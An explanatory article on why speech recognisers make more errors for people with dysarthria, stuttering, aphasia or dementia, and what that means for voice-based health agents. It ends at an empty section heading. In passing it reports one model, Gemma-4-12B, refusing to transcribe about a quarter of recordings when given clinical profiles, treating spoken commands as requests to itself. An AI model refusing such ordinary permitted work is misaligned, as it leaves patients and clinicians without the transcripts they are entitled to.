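# Speech recognition errors for atypical, clinical and dialect speech, and what they mean for conversational health agents

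## How does a speech recogniser work, and how are its errors counted?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. Most people have used one to dictate a message, read live captions or get through a telephone menu. Recognisers also transcribe speech for conversational health agents, which are programs that talk with patients about their health by voice or text. On clear speech in a standard variety of English, the best recognisers now make about two errors per hundred words. They make more errors for many people whose speech is affected by illness or injury, and for speakers of some dialects, largely because developers train them on recordings that contain few such speakers. In a conversation about medication or suicide, one wrong word can change the agent's reply to the patient.

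### Atypical speech and dialect

Atypical speech differs from most training recordings because of a motor, language, fluency, voice or cognitive condition. Dysarthria is slurred, weak or badly timed speech caused by damage to the nerves or brain areas that control the speech muscles. Common causes are Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. People who have only dysarthria know which words they want to say, but their muscles do not shape the sounds properly.

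Aphasia is a language disorder, usually caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find words and to build or understand sentences. It often impairs writing and typing too. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that people with aphasia may therefore have few alternatives when a voice system fails.

Stuttering interrupts speech with repeated sounds, stretched sounds and blocks in which no sound comes out, while vocabulary and grammar stay intact. Voice disorders affect the vocal folds or how a person uses them, making the voice hoarse, breathy, strained or very faint. Cognitive impairment, as in dementia, often leaves pronunciation clear but causes long pauses, vague words and sentences that drift off topic. These conditions overlap, and a single stroke can cause both dysarthria and aphasia. Several of them also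 increase disfluencies, which are the pauses, fillers, repetitions, prolongations and broken-off words that occur occasionally in everyone's speech.

A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares, with its own regular sounds and grammar. Speakers of African American English, for example, follow shared rules, and their dialect is not a disorder for a clinician to treat. Recognisers can also misrecognise their speech, but the term "atypical speech" does not cover it.

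### From sound wave to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the usual steps. A microphone delivers a string of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second, that trace air pressure. Software cuts the string into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis, frequency along the other and loudness as brightness. Most recognisers use a log-mel spectrogram, which groups the frequencies into 80 or 128 bands that are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as human hearing does. In the word "hurt", the vowel appears as a few bright horizontal bars, and the "t" as a short gap followed by a burst.

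A neural network called the encoder then converts this picture into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the sound around each moment. In Whisper, an open recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, the first layers combine three neighbouring frames at a time, covering a little over 40 milliseconds of sound. This is long enough to capture the lips closing in a "p" or the glide from a consonant into a vowel. Later layers relate each moment to the rest of the recording, up to 30 seconds of it.

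Developers train the network on recordings paired with transcripts, rather than writing rules for it, and adjust it until its output matches the transcripts. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Jurafsky and Martin note that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the variety the system was trained on, and that regional dialects, ethnic dialects and children's speech can be quite difficult for a system that wasn't trained on them.

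The last component, the decoder, turns the vectors into text. For each slice of sound, one design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), assigns a probability to each letter or word fragment and to a "blank" that stands for no new letter. Software then merges repeats and deletes the blanks. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's course notes, *Natural Language Processing* (2023), "d o o o g" becomes "d o g". The letter for each slice is chosen independently of the letters chosen for the others, although the encoder has already mixed in sound from the surrounding slices.

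The other main design writes text piece by piece, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. The decoder picks each word or fragment using both the encoder's vectors and the text it has produced so far, and stops when it produces an end marker. Because the number of words isn't strictly tied to the length of the sound, the decoder can produce a transcription hallucination, a phrase or sentence with no counterpart in the audio. In many recent systems, this decoder is a large language model already trained on text alone.

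Writing word by word is more accurate but slower. A version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) with figures from 27 March 2026 compares 86 systems. All of the top nine whose design is public wrote text word by word. The best CTC system came 34th but processed audio about five times as fast as the leader. Transducers, which step through the sound in order but also take account of the text so far, came tenth at best.

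A speech recogniser's accuracy comes partly from predicting words from their context. If a passing lorry drowns out one word in "I do not ___ to hurt myself", a decoder that has learned which words tend to occur together will usually fill in "want". The same mechanism can cause errors when the sound is unclear because of how the person speaks. The decoder then relies more on its predictions, and its output shifts towards what most people in the training data would have said.

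In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) replaced spoken numbers in test recordings with silence and ran eleven open recognisers on the result. On LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, the strongest models still wrote the exact missing number up to about 40% of the time. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, reproduces one of the clips, in which a politician mentions the draft budget for a particular year. The researchers had silenced the year, but one model still wrote "2011".

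Word expectations explain only part of this. Several models recovered fewer numbers from new recordings of the same kind. For four of them, the surrounding audio almost stopped helping when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. Lebryk and colleagues infer that these models also respond to acoustic cues that mark a recording as part of a familiar public test. How often a recogniser would invent a number in a patient's speech is therefore unknown, though the rate is probably below 40%. Even so, a transcript can include a plausible number when the audio contained none.

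### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, testers compare its output with a reference transcript that a person has made or checked. A program lines the two up and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that separates them. Each change is a substitution (S), a deletion (D) or an insertion (I). With N as the number of words in the reference, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

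Suppose a patient says "I do not want to hurt myself", which is seven words. If the recogniser drops "not", the transcript reads "I do want to hurt myself", which means the opposite. This single deletion gives a WER of 1/7, or 14%. If the transcript instead reads "I I do not want to to hurt myself", the two insertions give a WER of 2/7, or 29%, which is twice as high even though the meaning is still clear.

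WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions have no upper limit. A recogniser that writes "yes it is" for "yes" scores 200%. On the *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard*, the smallest version of Whisper averages 145.71% over five collections of Danish speech.

WER counts every word error equally. Seyedi (2023), in *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services*, illustrates a substitution with "feel" in place of "fill", which counts the same as any other wrong word. Recognisers with similar WERs can therefore differ in how well they preserve important details. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, used 300 clips of workplace speech containing 1,482 values that later software would need exactly right, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two recognisers scored close to 10% WER, but one preserved 87.31%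 of the values and the other 78.81%. In a clinic, the obvious things to check would be drug names, doses and negations, and WER gives them no extra weight.

The score also depends on how testers edit the text before counting errors. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists its steps in the *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, which include putting everything in lower case, removing "uh" and "um", expanding contractions and treating "twenty five" and "25" as the same. Most of these steps are harmless for fluent speakers, but they can determine the score for disfluent ones. Mei and colleagues give the example of a speaker with aphasia who said "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". If a recogniser writes "he wanted to they were having a ball", it has made no errors when compared with a reference that leaves out the false start. Against a reference that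 removes only the "um" and the broken-off "H-", it has deleted three words out of eleven, a WER of 27%.

A group's WER also depends on how testers average it. They can pool all the words the group produced, which gives longer recordings more weight, or calculate a rate for each recording and average the rates. In the audit by Mei and colleagues, which used transcripts from October 2023, the second method gave WERs four to nine percentage points higher than the first. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come from the averaging method. Comparisons within one study are much safer because every group gets the same treatment.

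### Two designs of voice agent

A cascade is a voice agent in which a recogniser turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply and a synthesiser speaks it. The agent also has to detect when the speaker has finished a turn, which is called endpointing. Artificial Analysis notes that developers often run a separate model for this.

The language model in a basic cascade receives only the words, without the slurring, hesitation or tone of voice, or any sign that the recogniser's second-best guess was nearly as likely as its first. NVIDIA, which sells components for such agents, warns that transcription failures carry through to the language model and the synthesiser. If the recogniser drops "not", the language model receives a fluent sentence with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

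A speech-native model takes in audio directly rather than a transcript, so in principle it can use a tremor or a long pause that a transcript would lose. Its mistakes are harder to count because its replies are not based on a transcript that testers could compare with a reference. Testers can ask such a model to transcribe, and some general models do this well. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* gives a WER of 2.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had not specifically trained for transcription.

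WER may be an imperfect guide to what the model picks up in conversation. Lebryk and colleagues found that phrases missing from a model's transcript could reappear when they asked for a translation of the same audio, so a model can apparently retain words that it does not write down. WER also cannot show whether the reverse happens, with a good transcript followed by a poor reply.

### How accurate recognisers are on ordinary speech

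In autumn 2026, the lowest WER on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 1.7%, for a preview model from Alibaba. ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 followed at 1.9% and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 at 2.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, scored between 2.8% and 3.6% depending on its settings. Whisper Large v3, an open model from 2023, ranged from 4.1% to 10.1% depending on which company hosted it.

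These scores come from about eight hours of English. Half of each score is based on a private collection of speech typical of what people say to voice agents, and the rest on speeches in the European Parliament and company earnings calls. Error rates differ by kind of speech. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the earlier Scribe v2 at 1.6% on the voice-agent recordings, 1.8% on the parliamentary speeches and 4.1% on the earnings calls. Results also varied more between services for live recognition, which a voice agent needs. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured error rates from 3.6% to 11.9% across live services.

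Error rates are higher on the Open ASR Leaderboard, where the best averages in March 2026 were 5.42% on short English recordings and 7.32% on long recordings. It includes harder material, such as meetings, and some of its reference transcripts are wrong. Lebryk and colleagues found likely errors in roughly 3% of the reference words in its parliamentary set, so a recogniser can score below 3% there only by reproducing mistakes. The six models with the lowest WER on that set were also the six that most often copied its errors. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes one response, a group of private test sets that developers cannot tune their models to. Artificial Analysis corrected the parliamentary transcripts and keeps its voice-agent recordings private, so its figures are the better guide to ordinary speech.

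WER depends on the kind of talk, so 2% is not a suitable benchmark for all speech. In rough figures that Jurafsky and Martin collected from 2023 and 2024, WER was 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers and 11% for calls between relatives. Much of what patients say to a clinician is more like the calls than the audiobooks. A fair estimate of how much a speech condition or a dialect adds to the error rate therefore needs a comparison group doing the same kind of talking, with the same recogniser.

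## Why is slurred or weak speech hard to recognise?

People with dysarthria usually use ordinary wording, but their speech does not sound like the examples the recogniser learned from. The effect depends heavily on severity. In a 2025 test of commercial services, the best made one or two errors per hundred words on mild dysarthria, and every service made more than fifty on severe dysarthria.

### What dysarthria does to the sound

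Many consonants need an exact movement that lasts a few hundredths of a second. To say "t", the tongue seals off the air behind the upper teeth and then releases it, which produces the short gap and the burst on a spectrogram. A weak or slow tongue may not complete the seal. Air then leaks through, filling the gap with noise and weakening the burst, so the "t" starts to sound like an "s" or disappears. Similarly, if the soft palate does not close off the nose, "b" sounds more like "m" and "d" more like "n".

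The position of the tongue and jaw determines the vowel and sets the frequencies of the bright bars on the spectrogram. When the tongue moves less, these frequencies shift towards the middle of their range, and "bit", "bet" and "bat" begin to sound alike. A sound that matched one word in the training data now matches several.

Timing also helps distinguish words. English speakers hold the vowel longer in "bead" than in "beat", and listeners use that length to tell the words apart, but the cue is much less useful when a speaker stretches every vowel. A pause inside a word can look like the boundary between two words, while rushed speech runs neighbouring words together. A breathy voice adds hiss across the spectrogram, and a faint one makes the quieter consonants hard to distinguish from background noise.

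Many speakers with dysarthria say the same word differently from one attempt to the next, which makes their speech harder for a recogniser to learn. Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues, in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, list this variability among the features of dysarthria in children, along with imprecise articulation and uneven loudness. If a speaker instead turned every "t" into "s", a recogniser could learn the rule from a modest number of recordings.

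The mix of distortions depends on which part of the motor system is damaged. Weak muscles cause flaccid dysarthria, which tends to sound breathy and nasal. Stiff muscles cause spastic dysarthria, which is slow and strained. Poor coordination causes ataxic dysarthria, which has an irregular rhythm and unpredictable errors. In Parkinson's disease the movements are usually too small, and the speech is quiet, flat in pitch and sometimes rushed. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, often combines weakness with stiffness. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026), an analysis of 3,374 speakers, reports that the loss of contrast between sounds differs by cause and follows similar patterns across languages.

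We would therefore expect a recogniser to miss words when speech is quiet and rushed, and to split words or add extra ones when it is slow and broken. There is little direct evidence for this, partly because some of the standard recordings come without loudness measurements.

### From unclear sounds to wrong words

A decoder's design affects what its errors look like. Aboeitta, Sharshar and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, compared several designs on TORGO, a Canadian collection of recordings that includes eight speakers with dysarthria. When one speaker said "The hotel owner shrugged", a CTC system, which predicts letters for each short slice of audio, produced "otl omner shrugg". Whisper, which generates text word by word, produced "the hotel man". A reader can see that the CTC transcript is wrong and could nearly repair it, but Whisper's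 is fluent and gives no hint that "owner" and "shrugged" are missing.

A third system joined Whisper's encoder to Vicuna, an open large language model, and got the sentence right. Its average WER on TORGO was 21%, against 38% for Whisper and 50% for the CTC system. However, TORGO's speakers read overlapping sets of sentences, so the language model may have learned some of the test sentences during training, which weakens the evidence that more knowledge of language in the decoder helps. When Aboeitta and colleagues trained the same system on TORGO and tested it on UASpeech, a collection of single words, WER rose to 87%. Training on UASpeech and testing on TORGO gave 88%. Single words give the decoder no sentence context, which explains some of the errors on UASpeech but not those on TORGO.

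### Error rates by severity

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) give the most detailed figures for commercial services. They sent 732 TORGO recordings to eight services on 17 and 18 September 2025. Four were conventional recognisers: AssemblyAI, Whisper large-v3 and two versions of Deepgram's Nova-3. The other four were speech-native models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google. None of the eight received any training on the speakers.

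| Severity | Speakers | Recordings | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The speech-native models had no advantage on severe dysarthria, where we might expect better use of context to help most. Medical vocabulary did not help either. Deepgram's medical version did slightly worse than its standard version on moderate dysarthria (23.8% against 21.8%) and about the same on severe dysarthria.

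Error rates for individual transcripts were often far from the averages. Across the eight services, about 10% of transcripts for the severe group were perfect, while 28% reached 100% WER, the maximum that the scoring allowed. Speakers with the same severity label also differed widely. One man in the severe group averaged 49% WER and another 78%. A person with severe dysarthria may therefore have one sentence transcribed correctly and the next completely wrong.

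Most of the errors on severely impaired speech were substitutions, and some of the resulting transcripts read fluently. For example, "The misguided souls have lost their way" became "The soldiers have lost." Transcripts with many wrong words rarely kept the meaning. When Alsayegh and Masood automatically scored similarity of meaning, only 23 of the 1,857 transcripts with a WER of 50% or more scored well.

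The test included only eight speakers, and its conditions favoured the software. *WavRx* (2024) notes that TORGO's speakers read English text from a screen. They wore a head-mounted microphone, and the test excluded utterances shorter than three words, such as "yes" or "stop". It also excluded TORGO's seven speakers without dysarthria, so it cannot show how much of each error rate is due to dysarthria rather than to the sentences or the recording.

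A much larger test comes closer to supplying that comparison. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, used 11,218 recordings of 437 people from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large American collection. Clinicians had rated features of each recording from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). Grouped by average rating, the results for two off-the-shelf recognisers were:

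| Average rating | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

The recordings rated 1 serve as a rough comparison group because they come from the same project and went through the same recognisers. Compared with these, WER is more than twice as high at a rating of 2 and about eight times as high at 3. A likely reason for the sharp rise from 2 to 3 is that the decoder can no longer rely on context. When one word in ten is unclear, the words around it are mostly right and help the decoder identify it, but when one in three is unclear, the surrounding words are often wrong too.

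How well speech is recognised depends on the cause of the impairment as well as its severity. Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 7.3% for people with Parkinson's disease, 17.6% for ALS, 22.7% for Down syndrome and 33.3% for cerebral palsy. These differences partly reflect how severe the speech in each group was, but Moure and colleagues also found that, above a rating of 2, WER rose fastest for cerebral palsy and Down syndrome.

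These figures are reliable for mildly and moderately impaired speech but less so for more severe impairment. Two-thirds of the recordings come from people with Parkinson's disease, none come from people who have had a stroke, and only ten have an average rating of 5. The shortage of severe cases is a serious gap, because 80–90% of people with ALS eventually develop severe dysarthria, according to *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model* (2025).

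### People fail too

Researchers in the Netherlands have studied severe dysarthria in more depth, but in very few people. *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) tested twelve recognisers on 3.3 hours of reading and 0.4 hours of spontaneous speech from one 35-year-old man. All twelve did very badly, and nearly all did worse on his spontaneous speech.

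Google's Chirp 2 had the lowest WER of the twelve recognisers on every set of Dutch and Flemish recordings from speakers without dysarthria. It had the highest WER on this man's speech because it inserted a lot of text he had not said. Whisper large-v3 did best on his speech. A ranking based on ordinary speech can therefore be a poor guide to which recogniser suits a patient with dysarthria.

In June 2026 the same laboratory tested human listeners as well as recognisers on a single Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, probably the same man (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*). The listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers (Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Omnilingual) all averaged more than 70% WER. Recognisers fine-tuned on the man's own speech did better than the listeners, but their WER was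 still above 23%.

Much of the information needed to identify the words was in the sound, even though the listeners could not understand it. The personalised models worked from the same kind of recordings and recovered far more of the words. The listeners and the off-the-shelf recognisers lacked information about how this man pronounces things. Sanders, Ruiter and colleagues (2002) had already concluded in *Automatic recognition of dutch dysarthric speech* that recognisers trained on the individual speaker were feasible.

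Outperforming listeners is also less impressive than it sounds. Choi and colleagues point out that familiarity with the speaker, with dysarthria or with the test sentences can change how much a listener understands. The fairest comparison for a personalised model would be with a partner, parent or carer who talks with the speaker every day, and such a person might do much better than 70%.

People and recognisers seem to struggle with the same speakers. Choi and colleagues had 168 adults and five recognisers transcribe 20 children with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy. For four of the five recognisers, the share of words they got right correlated strongly with the share the adults got right. Clinicians might be able to use this to measure how intelligible a child is. But it also means that a health agent is likely to misunderstand the same patients whom strangers misunderstand most. A stranger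 usually notices and asks the patient to repeat, whereas the rest of the agent's system has no reason to ask when it receives a grammatical but wrong transcript such as "The soldiers have lost".

### Does it help to describe the speaker to the model?

Speech-native models accept written instructions along with the audio, and a clinic often knows a patient's diagnosis. If an instruction such as "the speaker has cerebral palsy" improved recognition enough, the model would not need training on the patient's voice.

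On TORGO, instructions helped two models by keeping their transcripts in English. Alsayegh and Masood told the four speech-native models to transcribe the English speech word for word. On severe dysarthria, WER fell from 60.1% to 52.9% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to about 55% for GPT-4o Mini. Without the instruction, both models had often switched to another language. GPT-4o did so in 38 of the 284 severe recordings, once turning "Usually minus several buttons" into "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. With the instruction, such outputs fell to eleven at most. A longer prompt that described slurred speech and told the models not to guess worked about as well as a two-sentence one. The Gemini models seldom changed language and did not benefit consistently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate dysarthria rose from 22.5% to as much as 27.1%.

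Moure and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly by giving ten speech-native models the same recordings with increasing amounts of clinical detail. They first asked only for a transcript, then added the diagnosis and a short account of how it affects speech. The fullest prompt also listed the clinicians' ratings for each recording, such as 4 out of 7 for imprecise consonants.

With the full profile, WER changed by less than one percentage point for five models and rose by 5 to 20 points for the other five. The largest improvement was 2.3 points, for an IBM model outside the main comparison that still had a WER of 21.3%. Some models repeated words, apparently imitating the disfluencies in the profile. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, declined to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4% without the profile. It often treated a short spoken command as a request to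 itself and answered that it could not comply.

To find out whether the models were using the clinical content at all, the researchers replaced it. These are the results for Voxtral-Small, an open model from the French company Mistral:

| Text supplied with the audio | WER |
|---|---|
| Request for a transcript only | 13.9% |
| Correct clinical profile | 18.9% |
| Profile of a speaker with a different diagnosis | 19.0% |
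| Unrelated text of the same length | 17.0% |
| Extra transcription instructions of the same length | 15.3% |

The correct profile was no better than the wrong one. The model evidently had not learned to connect "imprecise consonants" with how a particular "t" sounds, and the extra text mostly interfered with recognition.

Training worked far better than description. Moure and colleagues fine-tuned Voxtral-Small on recordings from about 350 people and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that they never tested it on a speaker it had trained on. WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. They adjusted only the language-model part and left the audio encoder unchanged, so the encoder's vectors must already have contained much of the necessary information, which the model needed to learn to use.

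Including clinical profiles in the fine-tuning brought WER to 6.6%, a difference well within chance, and a wrong profile again did as well as a correct one. The study does report a benefit for the hardest recordings: where the model fine-tuned without profiles had a WER above 40%, the model with profiles scored about 12 points lower. But this gap may be due to how the recordings were selected. If recordings are chosen because one model did badly on them, a second model of equal quality will tend to do better on them simply because it makes different mistakes. It will also tend to do worse on the recordings the first model did well on, and the study found this too. A clinic could not select the hard recordings this way anyway, because it would first need the correct transcripts.

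The gains from fine-tuning on audio alone reached every diagnosis in the test, but unequally:

| Cause | Speakers | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

After fine-tuning, error rates for people with Parkinson's disease or ALS were as low as those that off-the-shelf recognisers reach only on nearly normal speech. The word error rate (WER) for people with cerebral palsy was still higher than the rate for people with Parkinson's disease before fine-tuning. Training on other people's voices was not enough for the most severe speech, as the fine-tuned model still had a WER of 61.6% on the 21 recordings that the study classed as severe.

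## What goes wrong when speech contains pauses, repetitions and lost words?

Stuttering, aphasia and dementia can break up the flow of speech while leaving most of the sounds clear, whereas dysarthria changes how words sound. A voice system may treat a pause as the end of the speaker's turn and reply too early. It may transcribe a repetition as a wrong word, or drop real words along with the repetition. Sometimes it fills a silence with words that nobody said.

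### Pauses and the end of a turn

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for silence. A small program called a voice activity detector labels each moment as speech or not speech, and a timer starts when the speech stops. If the timer runs out before the person speaks again, the agent replies. According to *People Making Conversation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Realtime waits 500 milliseconds by default, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also waits 500 milliseconds.

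In the Turkish recordings used for *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), the median pause inside a turn lasted 0.50 seconds, so an agent that replies after half a second of silence would interrupt about half of these pauses. To interrupt no more than one in ten, it would have to wait 1.38 seconds, and it would then wait just as long to reply when the speaker had finished. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes the same compromise between interrupting slow speakers and delaying replies.

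*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found far more silence in the speech of people with aphasia than in that of a control group. In interview recordings cut into segments of about one sentence, silence or very weak sound filled on average 41% of a segment (6.8 seconds) for speakers with aphasia and 15% (1.3 seconds) for the control group. A person who stutters can also be silent during a block while still trying to produce the next sound, and a timer cannot distinguish this from a finished turn.

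A patient might say "I took two tablets", stop for a second, and add "no, one". If the system ends the patient's turn after half a second of silence, it sends only "I took two tablets" to the language model. The agent starts to reply, and the correction either interrupts the reply or is missed.

When Mei and colleagues were preparing their audit of six services on aphasic speech, Microsoft Azure's default mode treated long silences as the end of the recording and stopped transcribing, which gave a WER of 79%. Azure's continuous mode, which keeps transcribing through silence, had an error rate in line with the other services, so most of the 79% came from speech that the default mode never transcribed.

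Many newer endpointers also use the words or the intonation. For example, a model can learn that a speaker who pauses after "I took my tablets at" is likely to continue. *TurnBench* (2026) found that detectors based on sound alone exceeded its limit on false alarms, while those that used language stayed within it. Two OpenAI settings that differed only in endpointing had sharply different false-alarm rates. But the gain can be small. In the Turkish recordings, a fine-tuned model that scored the text shortened the delay by only about a tenth of a second at the same interruption rate.

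Speech-native models also have difficulty with pauses within a turn unless developers train them for it. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that open models built to listen and speak at the same time did very badly on these pauses without specific training.

Word-based endpointing may also help people with aphasia less than it helps other speakers. Someone who says only "Tuesday, doctor" may have finished, although the words look incomplete. Someone who stops after "I saw the doctor" may still be searching for the name of a drug.

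*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice-agent set-ups on recordings of real people with five kinds of disfluency. GPT-Realtime interrupted least often, but still did so 13.5% of the time. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest but replied in only 78.0% of cases. A cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser always replied but took about ten seconds. All the set-ups had trouble when speakers corrected themselves, as in the tablet example. The benchmark covers everyday disfluency, and the agents would probably interrupt people with longer pauses more often.

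Developers can reduce the problem without improving speech recognition. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) recommend that systems for people with dementia wait longer before deciding that the speaker has finished. They also describe a button that lets the user start and stop the recording, so the system doesn't have to detect the end of a turn.

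### Repetitions and lost words

When a speaker says "dif- dif- different", a speech recogniser can mistake the broken-off syllables for words they resemble. *STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the repeated syllables of "different" are transcribed as several separate words.

When a recogniser writes word by word, a wrong word becomes part of the context for the words after it. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested a recording of a person who stutters saying "I had the th the th th therapy". Canary, an NVIDIA recogniser of this kind, transcribed it as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The transcript kept the repetitions in a distorted form but lost "therapy", the most important word.

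Speech recognition makes more errors on some kinds of stuttering than on others. Toyin and colleagues matched the recordings to clinicians' labels and found the fewest errors on stretched sounds. A long "sss" still resembles a short one, and the rest of the word is intact. Errors were most frequent when speakers repeated part of a syllable or a unit of several syllables.

A recogniser can also leave out a repetition. In ordinary writing, a second "I want" rarely follows the first, so a word-by-word decoder is unlikely to output it. Speakers will often welcome this, but the recogniser can drop words they meant to say too. When one person said "for uh as long as I was in the workforce", Canary transcribed this as "for long-standing the workforce".

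People with aphasia may also say a word they did not intend, such as "fork" for "spoon", or change a word's sounds so much that the result is not a word. A decoder that strongly favours likely words may then write a familiar word in its place, which may not be the one the speaker wanted. *CLAP-Based Automatic Word Naming Recognition in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2026) notes that recognisers often do poorly on such speech. Even after training on AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews, their WER remains substantially higher on aphasic speech than on other speech.

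### Intended words or words produced?

The phrase "just kind of bur- bureaucratic stuff" can reasonably be transcribed in two ways. A verbatim transcript includes every sound, even the false start "bur-", while an intended transcript leaves out the disfluencies. Someone dictating a letter wants the intended version, but a speech therapist may need the verbatim one to see where the stuttering occurs.

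Toyin and colleagues scored 11 open recognisers against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 clips from FluencyBank, a collection of interviews with people who stutter. None of the recognisers had any extra training for the test. Four of the results show how much the choice matters:

| Recogniser | How it writes text | WER, intended words | WER, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Word by word | 13.9% | 22.0% |
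| Whisper large-v3 | Word by word | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA Transducer | Transducer | 23.8% | 28.3% |
| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

The CTC model was the best of the 11 on verbatim transcripts but only fifth on intended ones. It depends more on the sound at each moment, so it tends to keep repetitions, while Canary and Whisper tend to leave them out. Toyin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's models were trained mostly on the same data, which suggests that the design of the decoder contributes to this difference. However, the design does not guarantee accuracy, since another word-by-word model, from the SpeechBrain project, had a WER above 60% on both kinds of transcript.

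These figures do not show how much stuttering adds to the error rate, because the test had no fluent speakers. The scoring also counted differences in form as errors, such as Whisper's "20 percent" where the reference had "twenty percent", so Whisper's true error rate is probably a little lower. Even so, 14% from the best model is high for speakers whose vocabulary and grammar are intact. Toyin and colleagues found that 40% of Canary's errors on clips with particular kinds of stuttering were insertions, which include repetitions and fragments that it had failed to remove.

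Researchers rarely score both versions. Toyin and colleagues reviewed recognition papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that scored both. Papers may therefore rate a recogniser as the best for stuttered speech because it leaves the stuttering out of its transcripts.

Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia, all from one support group in Boston, to compare versions of the same sentence, from fully verbatim to fully cleaned. All six preferred the cleanest version, which had no fillers, fragments or repetitions, and agreed that it best matched what the speaker had meant. Some were open to a fuller transcript for following their progress in therapy. Six people from one group cannot represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers support scoring everyday tools against the words the speaker intended.

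The choice of reference transcript also changes which service ranks best. Rev AI had the highest WER of the six services on aphasic speech (78%) when the references kept every filler and fragment, and the lowest (19%) when they were fully cleaned. Presumably it omits most fillers, which adds thousands of deletion errors if the reference includes them and none if it doesn't. Microsoft narrowly beat AssemblyAI when the researchers removed only fillers, and narrowly lost to it when they removed fragments and repetitions too.

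A conversational health agent mostly needs the intended words, since it has to act on what the patient means. But a person or program must decide which words were intended. Deleting the repeated words from "you're you're you're a bully" is safe, but in "two, three tablets", a clean-up program would have to guess whether the speaker was correcting a number or giving a range.

Xu and colleagues use a language model to repair transcripts. Several copies of GPT-4o propose repairs, and another evaluates the proposals and can trigger further attempts. On English recordings from FluencyBank, this lowered the WER of a small Whisper model from 21.5% to 15.4%. Canary had a slightly lower WER without any repair, though on a different selection of recordings. Because the repair works from the text, it may turn an obviously garbled sentence into a fluent but wrong one. Xu and colleagues interviewed 16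 people who stutter, and about a third wanted to see the original transcript beside the repaired one, which would let them catch such mistakes.

Clinicians may need other measures. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia* counts errors on nouns and verbs separately and compares the length of grammatical links between words in the transcript and in the speech. A recogniser that corrects grammar could score well on WER while removing from the transcript the symptoms a therapist wants to assess.

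### How large is the gap for aphasia?

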